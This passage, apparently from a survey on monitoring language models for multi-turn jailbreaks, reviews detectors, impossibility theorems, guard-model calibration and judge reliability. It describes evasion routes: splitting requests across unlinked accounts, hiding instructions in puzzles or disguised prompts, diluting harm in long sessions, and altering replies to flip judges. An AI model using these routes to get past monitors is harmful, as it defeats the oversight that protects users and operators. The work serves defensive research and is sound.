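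Ma's team tested THRD on two small open-weight models against two automated attack programs. In X-Teaming, several models plan and revise an attack together, while Tempest explores many branches of a conversation at once. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 73% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, the program and the set of harmful requests. With THRD, they succeeded 0.2% to 4.0% of the time.

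The history check accounts for much of this. In one of the X-Teaming tests, removing it raised the attack success rate from 1.6% to 26.1%. Removing the rating of the current message instead raised it to 25.4%, so neither can substitute for the other. The order of the earlier messages mattered less. In a test with Tempest, shuffling them before the history check raised the success rate only from 0.7% to 1.3% on one model and from 0.8% to 1.2% on the other.

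The attackers in these tests adapted in a limited sense. Both programs choose their next message based on the model's replies, so they can react to a refusal. They did so when the researchers removed the rule that makes refusals permanent, and the success rate in the X-Teaming test rose from 1.6% to 5.2%. But nobody designed an attack around THRD's prompts and scoring. Ma and colleagues say that such attacks may make THRD less effective, as may attacks that spread their intent over much longer conversations. In the X-Teaming tests, THRD caught nearly all attacks within three turns, which suggests that they were not very gradual.

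The effect on ordinary users is also uncertain. THRD raised the refusal rate on harmless questions that sound dangerous from 9.6% to 12.4% on one model and from 16.0% to 18.8% on the other. The test used single questions, so it did not measure how often THRD would lock a harmless user out of a long conversation. The checks also took 15 to 22 seconds per turn on one consumer graphics card.

A trained classifier can read a conversation using less compute. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that summarizes each turn with a small language model and relates the turns to one another with a second network. On 14,038 conversations, it detected 92.1% of the attacks with 2.8% false alarms, while Claude Opus 4.7, used as a judge, detected 78.3% with 5.8% false alarms. When the researchers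 replaced the second network with a plain average of the turn summaries, detection fell to 75.6% and false alarms rose to 4.6%. Averaging therefore loses useful information even when the monitor averages turn summaries, which contain much more information than scores.

Hu and colleagues leave robustness against adaptive attackers to future work. Their classifier also keeps only the last 24 turns, so it loses any earlier evidence. In *DeepContext*, Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) warn that an attacker can defeat such a window by spreading the attack over more turns than it holds. Their detector instead updates a compact memory after each turn, so it has no fixed cut-off, although the memory may still lose details. It outperformed monitors without memory on 210 recorded attacks and 800 harmless conversations, but this test also included no attacker who adapted to the detector.

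Good results for history-based monitors can also come from a flaw in the test data. CoSafe is a public collection that contrasts gradual attacks with direct ones. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, found that every gradual attack in it had three user messages and every direct attack had one. A detector that only counted messages would have had a perfect AUROC of 1. Any rule that adds up evidence benefits from such a difference, because longer conversations give it more to add.

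Mishra's team therefore built a collection in which attacks and harmless conversations have the same length and similar topics. Three existing models that read the whole transcript still separated them almost perfectly. A weighted average of three signals taken from the history, such as how far the conversation had drifted from its opening, reached an AUROC of only about 0.60. But these conversations came from templates and language models. When the team switched to attacks written by people, with harmless conversations of equal length, Llama Guard 3 fell to 0.695 even though it read the whole transcript, while Qwen3Guard, another of the three models, stayed at 0.997.

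These history-based systems bring the first two views closer together, because a model that scores the whole conversation and raises an alarm at a fixed value adds up the evidence inside the score, as a defender of thresholds would recommend. Both sides also assume that the conversation contains evidence to find. Mishra and colleagues build this assumption into their definition of accumulated risk, which covers harmful conversations whose messages each look safe only if some function of the history can reveal the danger.

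## The case that some attacks leave nothing to score

Some attackers, perhaps including Brown's fraudulent job applicants, send messages that look like those of ordinary users even when a monitor reads them all together. A monitor that reads only the requests can't distinguish these attackers from ordinary users. Theorems also support this pessimistic view, and the simplest applies to every possible monitor.

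### The limit set by the monitor's view

A monitor's view is all the input it uses to decide whether to raise an alarm, which may be one message, a conversation, or an account's whole history. Views from harmless users have distribution $P$, and views from attackers have distribution $Q$. Any monitor raises an alarm only on the views in some set $A$. For a threshold monitor, $A$ is the set of views that score at least $\tau$. The false-alarm rate is $F = P(A)$, and the detection rate is $D = Q(A)$.

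The probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to a set never differ by more than the total variation distance $d$ between the two distributions, so

$$D - F = Q(A) - P(A) \le d.$$

A monitor that makes some decisions at random does no better. In effect, it picks the set $A$ at random, and since the difference is at most $d$ for every $A$, the average difference is also at most $d$.

If $d = 0.02$ and the operator accepts a false-alarm rate of 1%, the monitor detects at most 3% of attacks. In a million requests, of which 100 come from attackers, it would catch at most about three and raise about 10,000 false alarms. A different threshold changes both rates, but the detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most $d$. The same limit applies to a better classifier with the same view, so its AUROC is at most 0.52. When $d$ is zero, the two rates are equal, and an operator who wants to stop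 half the attackers has to turn away half the harmless users.

The value of $d$ depends on both the attacker and the view. An adaptive attacker who knows what ordinary users ask can choose requests that lower $d$, but only as far as the task allows, because the answers still have to be useful.

*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) warns against confusing the claim that an honest user could have sent the same request with the claim that $d$ is zero. Suppose that one in 1,000 harmless users asks a certain question, and one in ten attackers does. Asking it doesn't prove that a particular user is an attacker, but a monitor that flags the question would catch 10% of attackers and wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless users.

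A monitor's failure also doesn't show that $d$ is small. Xu built a test in which the distance is known exactly. An assistant answers a question about a user's personal details, and a monitor judges whether the answer reveals another customer's data. At $d = 0$, nine language models performed at chance, which is the best possible result. At $d = 1$, the leaked value was of the wrong type, such as a blood type in place of an address. A 20-line program classified every case correctly, while the models averaged 60.9%, with chance at 50%. In another test, telling the models to check the value's type raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. The tests involved data leaks, not gradual attacks, but they show that a missed attack may have left plenty of evidence.

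Hu and Wang's *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (July 2026) applies the same limit to systems of several AI agents.

### Ten requests instead of one

A monitor can exceed the detection limit for single requests by analyzing several together. Suppose attackers and harmless users each send ten independent requests, and the distance for each request is 0.02. The distance for all ten together is at most $10 \times 0.02 = 0.2$. With 1% false alarms, the ceiling on detection rises from 3% to 21%.

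*Computing the partition function of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model is hard on average* (2018), a statistical physics paper, contains a short proof of this rule. If the distance is 0.02, one can draw a harmless request and an attacker's request as a pair, each with its correct distribution, so that the two differ only 2% of the time. If one draws ten such pairs independently, the harmless sequence and the attack sequence differ only if at least one pair differs, which has a chance of at most 20% (more exactly, $1 - 0.98^{10}$, or 18.3%). Because the sequences are the same at least 80% of the time, no monitor can flag one more than 20 percentage points more often than the other.

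How close a monitor can get to this ceiling depends on how the requests differ. In one case, 2% of attackers' requests are of a kind that harmless users never send, and the rest look ordinary. Ten requests then include at least one of these 18% of the time, so the distance is about 0.18. In another case, harmless users split evenly between two kinds of request, and attackers choose one of them 52% of the time. The distance for a single request is 0.02, as in the first case, but for ten it is only about 0.05, because such a small excess is hard to distinguish from chance variation. Kontorovich (2024), in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*, proved that upper and lower bounds based only on the single distances must differ, in the worst case, by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ observations.

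After 100 requests, the distances in the two cases are about 0.87 and 0.16. Researchers have had a similar dispute about detecting AI-written text. Some used total variation to argue that detection would become impossible as machine writing approached human writing. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) argued in response that detectors should gather more samples as the two distributions become closer. According to the survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), if the samples are independent and each carries some evidence, the distance approaches 1 exponentially fast as samples accumulate. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) treats the two results as compatible, because detection depends on the distributions and on the amount and structure of the evidence. Waiting for more samples is less useful against an attacker, who can stop after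 ten requests if ten are enough.

Real requests are rarely independent, and the links between them can distinguish attackers from harmless users far better than the sum of the single-request distances suggests. For example, suppose 100 equally popular topics form 50 pairs whose topics are dangerous only in combination. Harmless users pick two topics independently at random, while attackers pick one at random and then ask about its partner. Each request is equally likely to concern any of the 100 topics, whoever sends it, so each single-request distance is zero. But an attacker's two requests always form a pair, and a harmless user's do so only 1% of the time, so the joint distance is 0.99.

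A monitor that flags pairs would catch every one of these attackers with a 1% false alarm rate. If every topic had the same harm score, a running total would show no difference between these attackers and ordinary users. The pair monitor's advantage would be smaller in practice, because ordinary users also ask about related topics together. Dependence between requests can also make extra requests useless for detection, since ten copies of a request give the monitor no more information than the first.

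### Harm as a property of meaning

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) bases its argument on what texts mean, not on how often people send them. The paper distinguishes syntactic filters, which check for fixed patterns such as banned words, from semantic filters, which judge what a text says or does. Most harm scores are semantic, because the harm in a set of instructions comes from what someone can do with them.

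Their first argument concerns computer programs, which language models can write. A program is harmful because of what it does when it runs. By Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. So no filter can correctly sort every program into harmful or harmless.

The theorem assumes idealized computers with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory, or to real replies, which have finite length, but they cite virus detection as evidence that the problem remains hard. However, a monitor doesn't have to be right about every program. If it blocked every program it could not show to be harmless, it would never miss a harmful one. It would also block some harmless programs, and Rice's theorem does not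 determine how many.

Glukhov and colleagues also give a proof for replies of limited length, where the filter sees only the reply and the user can get the model to rewrite its answer in any reversible form. If the filter does not know which form the user chose, any innocent-looking text might be a harmful reply in disguise. A filter that has to catch every disguise must therefore block everything, unless it counts nothing as harmful. The proof relies on which disguises are possible without accounting for how likely they are, which is the confusion Xu warns against. Glukhov and colleagues accept that it does not cover a monitor that reads prompts and replies together, as the classifier of Cunningham and colleagues does.

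The argument most relevant to gradual attacks concerns the decomposition attacks that Glukhov and colleagues call mosaic prompts. The attacker combines permissible answers from separate conversations into something the filter would have blocked. The filter never checks the pieces together, so coverage fails, as it did in the invented six-message conversation. Even a perfectly faithful score for each answer would not help.

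Mosaic prompts work only for an attacker who knows which pieces to request and how to combine them. Glukhov and colleagues illustrate this with the alphabet. Every dangerous text consists of harmless letters, but a user who could request the right letters in the right order would already know the text. The more the attacker already knows, the less the model contributes, so some researchers try to limit how much the answers reveal, whether or not anyone detects the attacker.

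A provider could also restrict the model to a small set of approved inputs and outputs and check every combination in advance. Glukhov and colleagues consider this option but concede that the model would then be little more than a large lookup table, and that the checking could require unreasonable resources.

### Filters that run faster than the model

A monitor can also receive all the evidence but have too little time to find it. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem about this situation in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Their filter is a program that reads each prompt and accepts or rejects it. Its developers can query the model while training the filter, but once deployed, the filter runs much faster than the model and has no access to the model's weights or other internals. It must also accept ordinary prompts, since otherwise it could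 reject everything.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to create but take a long computation to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. Cryptographers have several candidates, all based on unproved assumptions. The revised version of the paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), also lists among its assumptions the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

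Under these assumptions, for any sufficiently varied source of ordinary prompts, there is a model and a way to generate harmful prompts for it such that no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the ordinary ones. Each harmful prompt reads like an ordinary one but hides an instruction inside a puzzle. The model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but the filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle.

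The total variation distance in this construction is close to 1, because a monitor with unlimited time could solve the puzzles and separate the prompts almost perfectly. But the largest $D - F$ that a fast filter can achieve is tiny. Xu's version of the limit allows for such cases by counting only the alarm sets that a given class of monitors can produce. The filter meets the coverage condition, since it processes the whole prompt, but its score cannot meet the faithfulness condition.

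The theorem covers only filters that take far fewer than $t^{\varepsilon}$ steps, where $t$ is about the number of steps needed to solve the puzzle and $\varepsilon$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If $t$ were a million and $\varepsilon$ were one half, $t^{\varepsilon}$ would be only a thousand. The theorem therefore does not imply that a filter with a tenth or a hundredth of the model's computing power must fail.

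The proof also does not show that any existing model has such a weakness. It uses a specially built model that looks for puzzles and follows the instructions it finds in them. Ball and colleagues concede that this behaviour may be contrived, but they argue that an outside body needs filters that work for every model, so one counterexample is enough. They add that weaknesses in cryptography that once seemed artificial have repeatedly led to real attacks. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports that the results should hold for any filter-based system, which is more than the theorem establishes.

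Monitoring with little compute remains possible if the monitor can use the model's internals. The probes that Kramár and colleagues built read the model's activations, so they are not filters in Ball's sense, even though they use far less compute than the model. Once the model has solved a puzzle, its activations may contain the hidden instruction in a form that a probe could detect. Training the model to refuse may also help. The constructed model passes the hidden instruction to an ordinary model, and if that model would refuse the same request in plain words, the attacker gains nothing by hiding it.

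Ball and colleagues also prove that some harmful replies remain indistinguishable from harmless ones to filters that read both the prompt and the reply, even if the filters run longer than the model. For this proof, however, the authors construct the measure of harm as well as the model, as the restatement in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes clear. Applying that measure can take far more computation than the model or the filter can perform. The measure represents consequences that may appear only after someone acts on the reply. The authors note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to judge from the reply, so the theorem matters most for plans and advice whose effects are hard to foresee.

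The 2026 version adds a small experiment with two real filters, Llama Guard 2 and ShieldGemma, and 1,097 jailbreak prompts. Undisguised, 34% of the prompts got past Llama Guard and 79% got past ShieldGemma. The researchers then disguised the prompts so that a reader would have to decode them first. Depending on the disguise, 66% to 88% passed Llama Guard and 78% to 92% passed ShieldGemma. It is therefore a practical weakness when a model can decode prompts that its filter cannot. But the disguises were much simpler than the puzzles in the proof, so a more capable filter might have decoded them.

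### Which replies answer the theorems

Rice's theorem and Ball's show only that hard cases exist, so defenders of monitoring can fairly reply that these worst-case results are weak evidence about typical attackers. Even so, one undetectable strategy is enough to break a guarantee. The reply does not apply to the total variation limit, which holds for the attackers the operator actually faces, whatever the distance between their traffic and harmless traffic.

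Real attackers also make mistakes, and mistakes increase $d$. Suppose that one attacker in ten sends a request that no harmless user would send, while $d$ stays at 0.02 for the others. With 1% false alarms, a monitor could catch all the careless attackers and up to 3% of the rest, or 12.7% overall. That is more than four times the earlier ceiling, a useful improvement for an operator who wants to reduce misuse. But the theorem still limits detection of the careful attackers to 3%, and an adaptive attacker can learn to be careful.

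Reading several requests together answers the argument against monitors that judge each request alone. The inequality still holds, but it now applies to all the requests the monitor reads together, for which $d$ may be much larger, as in the example of the paired topics. A monitor that sees all the pieces also removes a premise of the mosaic argument, and Glukhov and colleagues recommend user monitoring and access controls. How much $d$ grows for real split tasks has to be measured. If many students ask the same six questions in the same week, an attacker who asks them will look ordinary even to a monitor that reads all six.

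Giving the monitor a longer history helps little in the setting of Ball's theorem, because a fast filter there cannot tell any of the harmful prompts from an ordinary one. The theorem no longer applies if the operator gives the monitor about as much computing power as the model, or access to the model's internals. Neither step guarantees that the monitor will succeed, since the proof shows only that fast outside filters can fail.

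To read requests together, the provider must also know which ones belong together. Suppose an attacker sends six common questions from six accounts that the provider cannot link, so they arrive mixed in with everyone else's. If each question normally arrives about 10,000 times a day, its daily count varies by around 100 by chance, and one extra request shifts the distribution of that count by a total variation distance of 0.004. If the six counts vary independently and nothing else about the requests stands out, the distance for all six is at most 0.024. A provider that accepted a false alarm on 1% of days would detect this attack at most 3.4% of the time.

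## Does the score track harm during an attack?

A monitor can read every message of an attack and still miss it if the score stays low while the harm grows. The proof in favour of thresholds rules this out by assuming that the score is faithful, meaning that it never falls more than $e$ below the true harm, whatever the attacker does. Nobody can measure $e$ directly, because that would mean trying every possible attack. Researchers instead measure how well a score ranks cases, how well calibrated it is, and whether a threshold keeps its error rates on new data. A score can fail any one of these tests while passing the others, and even one that passes all three may not be faithful.

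### Ranking, calibration and thresholds

Good ranking means that harmful cases score higher than harmless ones, which AUROC measures. Good calibration means that each score matches the frequency of harm among cases with that score, so about 70% of the cases scored 0.7 are harmful. Dividing all scores by ten would preserve the ranking but ruin the calibration. Conversely, if 1% of conversations are harmful and a monitor gives every conversation a score of 0.01, its calibration is perfect but its AUROC is 0.5.

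A threshold can stop working even when the ranking of conversations doesn't change. Suppose a service updates its assistant, and every conversation now scores 0.1 higher. The AUROC stays the same, but the old threshold flags more harmless users.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). A tester sorts a model's verdicts into $M$ groups by the confidence that the model reports, and compares the average confidence in each group with the share of verdicts that are correct. If group $m$ contains $n_m$ of the $N$ verdicts, then

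$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{accuracy}_m-\mathrm{confidence}_m\bigr|.$$

Suppose a model gives 80 verdicts with 95% confidence and gets 60 (75%) right, then gives 20 verdicts with 60% confidence and gets 12 (60%) right. Its confidence is off by 20 percentage points in the first group and by none in the second, so the error, weighted by group size, is $0.8 \times 20 + 0.2 \times 0 = 16$ percentage points.

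$e$ can be large even when the calibration error is zero. If 1,000 conversations all score 0.1 and 100 of them are harmful, the score is perfectly calibrated on them. But if each harmful conversation counts as a harm of 1, its score is 0.9 too low. An attacker who learns to produce harmful conversations that score 0.1 will always get past any threshold above 0.1.

### What a guard model's confidence is worth

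Guard models are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe, and their confidence often serves as a harm score. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured the calibration of nine guard models on 12 public datasets. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on replies, and the researchers consider anything above 10% poor. Several models had 90% to 100% confidence in most of their verdicts.

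A classifier can perform well on jailbreak prompts and still be poorly calibrated. WildGuard, the best classifier of these prompts, had an F1 score of 92.8% (F1 combines precision and detection rate), but its calibration error was 34.9%.

The team also tried to correct the confidence figures without retraining the models. The best-known method, temperature scaling, divides a model's raw outputs by a constant to make its confidence less extreme. It reduced the average error on replies for eight of the nine models, but every model's average stayed above 14%.

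In another experiment, Liu's team used three versions of Llama Guard to classify blank replies. The models gave these replies an average probability of being safe of 62% to 63% when the request was harmless, but only 16% to 29% when it was harmful. A blank reply can't help anyone do harm, so the scores largely reflected the request, even though the task was to classify the reply.

### Harmful requests and harmful replies

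A harmful request does no harm if the model refuses it. Many monitors still score the request so they can act before the model writes anything. Their developers test how well they separate harmful requests from harmless ones. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng et al., 2026) asks whether a score that passes this test also identifies the attacks that succeed.

They computed their score from the monitored model's attention, the weights that determine how much it draws on each part of its input. They inserted a short marker at a fixed place in the input, measured how strongly the model attended to it, and trained a classifier to turn these measurements into a harm score. On new prompts from the same source as the training data, the score had an AUROC of 0.985.

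The researchers then took 100 harmful and 100 harmless goals from a public test set, JailbreakBench. They wrote each goal once as a plain request and once reworded in a way people use to get around a model's safety training. They used the same five kinds of rewording for both sets, so the rewording could not show which goals were harmful. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, answered the prompts without the marker, and Llama Guard 3 labelled the replies.

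Rewording made the harmful requests more likely to draw a harmful reply and harder for the score to distinguish from harmless ones. The share that drew a harmful reply rose from 5% to 27%, while the AUROC for telling harmful goals from harmless ones fell from 0.936 to 0.803. Among the 100 reworded harmful requests, the AUROC for telling the 27 successes from the 73 failures was 0.220, far below the 0.5 expected from random scoring, so the successful attacks mostly scored lower than the failed ones.

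Luo and colleagues then used the score as a filter, with a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms (the actual rate was 5.7%). It blocked 31 attacks that the model would have refused anyway (42.5% of the failed attacks) and 4 of the 27 that would have worked (14.8%). With a threshold meant to give 10% false alarms, it blocked 80.8% of the failed attacks and 29.6% of the successful ones.

A developer who counted every attempted attack would report a 67% detection rate at the second threshold, more than twice the rate for attacks that worked. The same problem could affect any detection rate measured on attempts, including several that defenders of thresholds and running totals rely on. The CUSUM monitor that Pratap and colleagues tested showed a milder version of it.

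The filter still reduced the number of harmful replies from 27 to 23, and it stopped about 2.6 times as many successful attacks as random blocking would have at the same false-alarm rate. The reversed ranking explains only some of the misses. The researchers attribute 53% of them to requests that the filter would have missed even in plain form, 23% to the general drop in scores after rewording, and 24% to the reversal. At the looser threshold, the reversal's share rises to 53%.

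When an operator can tolerate only a few false alarms, a filter has to let some harmful requests through, so it matters whether those are the ones that will succeed. This filter let through a larger share of the harmful requests that worked than of those that failed. If false alarms didn't matter, the filter could block every harmful request and wouldn't need to predict which ones would succeed.

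One plausible reason the ranking reverses is that obvious harmfulness both raises a request's score and makes the model more likely to refuse it. Luo's team hypothesize that rewording a request weakens the internal signals the score relies on and separately changes whether the model complies.

### How far the reversal extends

The inserted marker did not cause the reversal. Four other ways of reading Llama's internal activity, one of which inserted nothing, gave AUROCs for success between 0.145 and 0.248. When the researchers sampled five replies to each prompt instead of one, the AUROC stayed between 0.202 and 0.252. A second judge, Qwen3-14B, accepted only 14 of the 27 successes, but the AUROC under its labels was again 0.220.

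Other models gave weaker results in the same direction. The team computed scores from Llama, Mistral and Qwen models and compared each model's scores with the replies of all three, which gave nine AUROCs. Six were clearly below chance and none was clearly above it. The reversals were weakest for Mistral's replies, because Mistral had already answered 68% of the plain harmful requests and there was little left for rewording to change. In another test, with seven published attack methods and two judges, six of 14 AUROCs were clearly below chance and again none was clearly above it.

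These 23 results all draw on the same 200 goals, so Luo and colleagues estimate that they provide about as much evidence as two and a half independent tests. Automated judges also produced all the labels, and their labels often conflicted. The results are strong evidence that a score that measures intent well can rank successful attacks below failed ones, but much weaker evidence of how often this happens across models and attacks.

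Llama Guard, which read only the text of the prompts, did not show the reversal. On the reworded requests, its AUROC was 0.840 for intent but only 0.507 for success, which is close to chance. On 350 adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak, another public collection, its AUROC for success was 0.625, versus 0.359 for the attention score. A text classifier may therefore avoid the reversal, but Llama Guard still predicted attack success poorly.

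The most encouraging result came when the researchers kept the measurements of Llama's internals but trained a new readout (the classifier that turns measurements into a score) to predict whether attacks would succeed. The new readout reached an AUROC of 0.930 on goals that it had not seen in training. When both scores blocked the same share of prompts, 6.2% of the harmful requests that got past the new score drew a harmful reply, compared with 35.4% of those that got past the old one. The model's internals therefore contained information about whether an attack would succeed before the model began its reply, and the old score missed it largely because of what the developers had trained it to predict.

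### Judging the reply instead

A monitor that reads the reply has to recognize harm in what the model wrote, but it doesn't have to predict whether an attack will succeed. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four automated judges on 596 replies, taking the majority verdict of three human annotators as correct. One judge was a classifier trained for this task, from the public benchmark HarmBench. The other three were small general-purpose models prompted to act as judges.

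The trained classifier flagged 97.4% of the harmful replies, and 83.5% of the replies it flagged were harmful. When the general-purpose judges flagged a reply, they were right 81% to 94% of the time, but they caught only 6%, 17% and 65% of the harmful replies. A developer who measured the same attack with each judge would get very different success rates.

Gao then altered replies that the judges had correctly flagged, leaving the harmful text in place. For the general-purpose judges, at least one alteration changed the verdict on 57% to 100% of the replies, depending on the judge. The trained classifier's verdict changed on only 3.4%. But when Gao used the classifier's weights to search for alterations, 21 of 30 confident verdicts changed.

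Two annotators independently checked a random sample of 80 altered replies whose verdicts had changed. They agreed on 75, and after resolving the other five, they found that all 80 still contained the harmful content. This is a direct failure of faithfulness, because the score fell below the threshold while the harm stayed the same.

Gao's results may not fully apply to deployed monitors. Gao edited the replies directly, whereas a real attacker has to get the model to write replies that fool the judge. Companies can also keep their classifiers' weights secret, which rules out the most effective attack in the test. The general-purpose judges had at most about seven billion parameters, and Gao did not tune their prompts, so larger models might do much better. However, the weakness also appears outside the laboratory, since harmless-looking replies led Anthropic to redesign its classifiers.

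Judges can also overrate harm. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *HarmMetric Eval*, count a reply as harmful only if it is unsafe, addresses the request and is useful to the person who asked. They tested nearly 20 measures of harm on over 3,500 pairs of prompts and replies, giving each credit for ranking harmful replies above harmless ones. The best scored 0.823 out of 1. Language model judges tended to overrate replies that agreed to help but contained nothing useful. Two old measures that count words shared with a reference answer did better than the judges, but a live monitor can't use them because it has no harmful reference answer.

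Overrating empty replies causes false alarms, which make it harder to lower the threshold, and inflates the attack success rates that researchers report. It does not invalidate the proof, which requires only that scores never fall too far below the harm.

Agreement among several judges is not a sufficient check. Xu asked two leading language models to review an early version of the test on leaked customer data, and both approved all 40 of its scenarios. A simple count then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could beat chance without looking at what had leaked. Three of Xu's findings no longer held after this flaw was corrected.

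### Scores over a conversation

In a gradual attack, the harmful content often appears only in the assistant's replies, while the user's messages stay mild. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) tested a score based only on the user's messages. They calculated how the model's parameters would have to change to make the model more likely to comply with a message, and compared the direction of that change with the direction typical of unsafe requests. They scored groups of up to three consecutive user messages and gave each conversation its highest group score.

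The results depended heavily on the harmless conversations used for comparison. A language model wrote the first set of 183, on everyday subjects such as cooking and travel. The score almost perfectly separated 537 human-written attacks from these, with an AUROC of 0.98. The AUROC fell to 0.76 when the comparison set was 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, chosen to match the attacks in length. The threshold transferred much worse than the ranking did. A threshold chosen on the artificial conversations flagged 8.7% of them but 90.9% of the real ones. Some of those alarms may have been justified, because a few of the real conversations contained jailbreak text, but those few can hardly explain a rate above 90%.

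The researchers also used an automated attack program to produce 149 successful gradual attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. The AUROC against the WildChat conversations was 0.50 when they scored each message alone and 0.31 when they scored messages in groups of three. In groups of three, most of the successful attacks therefore scored lower than a typical WildChat conversation. This is worse for a threshold monitor than Luo's reversal, in which successful attacks scored below failed ones but could still score above harmless traffic. Nobody had designed these attacks to keep the score low, so an adaptive attacker would probably do at least as well.

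Adding context did not help on this model. For the attacks written by people, the AUROC fell from 0.81 for single messages to 0.74 for all the user's messages together. On a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the full set of messages worked best, but the AUROC was only 0.59. SafeDream, however, improved a lot with earlier turns. This may be partly because SafeDream was trained on how conversations unfold, while this score compares the combined text with a fixed pattern taken from single requests.

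A score may also rise at the wrong time. The proof requires the score to keep up with the harm at every check, but an AUROC for whole sessions is the same whether the score rises before the harm or long after it. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, built about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents. In the harmful ones, they marked a window from the agent's first commitment to something harmful until it carried out the attacker's goal. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUROC of 0.95 on decomposition attacks, but all the monitors were poor at raising their first alarm inside the window. An alarm after the window is too late to prevent the harm, and an early alarm interrupts an agent that has done nothing wrong.

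Results on the same benchmark support judging what a model does rather than what others ask of it. Some of the benchmark's attacks hide a malicious instruction in material the agent reads, such as an email. Monitors that judged the agent's actions had an AUROC of 0.99 on these attacks, while monitors that judged the conversation's content had 0.52.

### Long sessions

Guard models can miss harmful text when much more harmless text surrounds it. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed short harmful and harmless samples inside neutral Wikipedia passages and varied the total length from about 250 to 32,000 words. They tested 15 guard models, counting strict and lenient settings separately. Between the shortest and longest texts, the share of harmful samples that the models detected fell by 50 percentage points on average, with drops ranging from 15 to 86 points. The share of harmless samples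 that they passed barely changed.

To test whether length alone caused the drop in detection, the researchers filled the space with copies of the harmful sample instead of neutral text. Detection fell from 85% to 68%, compared with 76% to 25% with neutral text. Most of the loss therefore came from dilution, the shrinking share of the text that was harmful.

If a monitor rescores the whole session at each check, the score may fall when the conversation turns to harmless subjects, even though the harm already done doesn't shrink. The monitor can guard against this by keeping the highest score so far, but that doesn't help when the harmful part comes after the session has already grown long.

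Chen and colleagues recovered some of the loss by dividing long texts into chunks and checking each one, which raised the average performance of six guard models by 22%. This works when the harmful passage fits inside a chunk. A decomposition attack may contain no such passage, so a monitor that checks each chunk separately can miss the attack.

Larger models show the same weakness on longer transcripts. *Classifier Context Rot* (2026) reports tests of three leading models of early 2026 (Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1) as monitors of AI coding agents. The researchers took transcripts in which an agent did something dangerous and added 800,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of harmless activity at the start. The monitors then missed the dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often as without the added activity. Longer reasoning and more frequent checks during the session usually helped. Regular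 reminders of what to look for helped with obvious attacks but not with subtle ones. Every attack in these tests occupied a short stretch of the transcript, and the researchers expect that attacks spread across a whole session could be even harder to catch.

Session length can even reverse the ranking of harmless and malicious sessions. In *Paranoid Monitors* (2026), standard monitors scored sessions in which agents carried out bank transfers. When sessions ran over 30,000 tokens, the monitors gave harmless ones higher suspicion scores than malicious ones.

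Some monitors get worse as sessions get longer and others don't, a difference that an average can hide. Xu had seven models compare two versions of the same session using an explicit rule, and lengthened the sessions from 2 turns to 64. Five models held steady or improved by up to 9 points. The other two, nearly perfect on short sessions, lost up to 39 points and ended barely above chance. Their results on short sessions didn't predict this drop, so a developer has to test each monitor at the session lengths expected in use.

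### What recalibration can restore

Recalibration fits a curve that converts raw scores into probabilities. Luo and colleagues fitted the curve on labelled prompts from the same source as their score's training data, then applied it unchanged to prompts from other sources.

| Test prompts | AUROC for intent | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | 0.985 | 4.5% | 0.9% |
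| WildJailbreak | 0.850 | 36.6% | 14.6% |
| Paraphrases | 0.858 | 20.3% | 6.5% |
| French translations | 0.778 | 23.2% | 12.3% |
| Translated and returned to English | 0.987 | 4.1% | 17.1% |

The curve worked well on familiar prompts and cut the error by about half or more on three of the unfamiliar sets. But it quadrupled the error on the English prompts that had been through translation, where the score was already accurate.

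A threshold set only on harmless prompts turned out to be too strict for WildJailbreak. The target was 1% false alarms, and the threshold produced 1.2% on familiar prompts. On WildJailbreak it produced only 0.2% and detected just 3% of the harmful prompts. A threshold fitted to that data would have detected 25%.

With enough labelled examples from the new traffic, a developer can refit the curve or use risk control to choose a new threshold. The average miss rate will then stay below its limit as long as future attacks resemble those examples. But this does not restore the guarantee, for two reasons.

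A recalibration curve normally rises with the score, so it cannot change the order of the cases. Any threshold on the new scores flags exactly the same cases as some threshold on the old ones. If successful attacks score below ordinary conversations, as most did in the test by Sheta and colleagues, they still will after recalibration.

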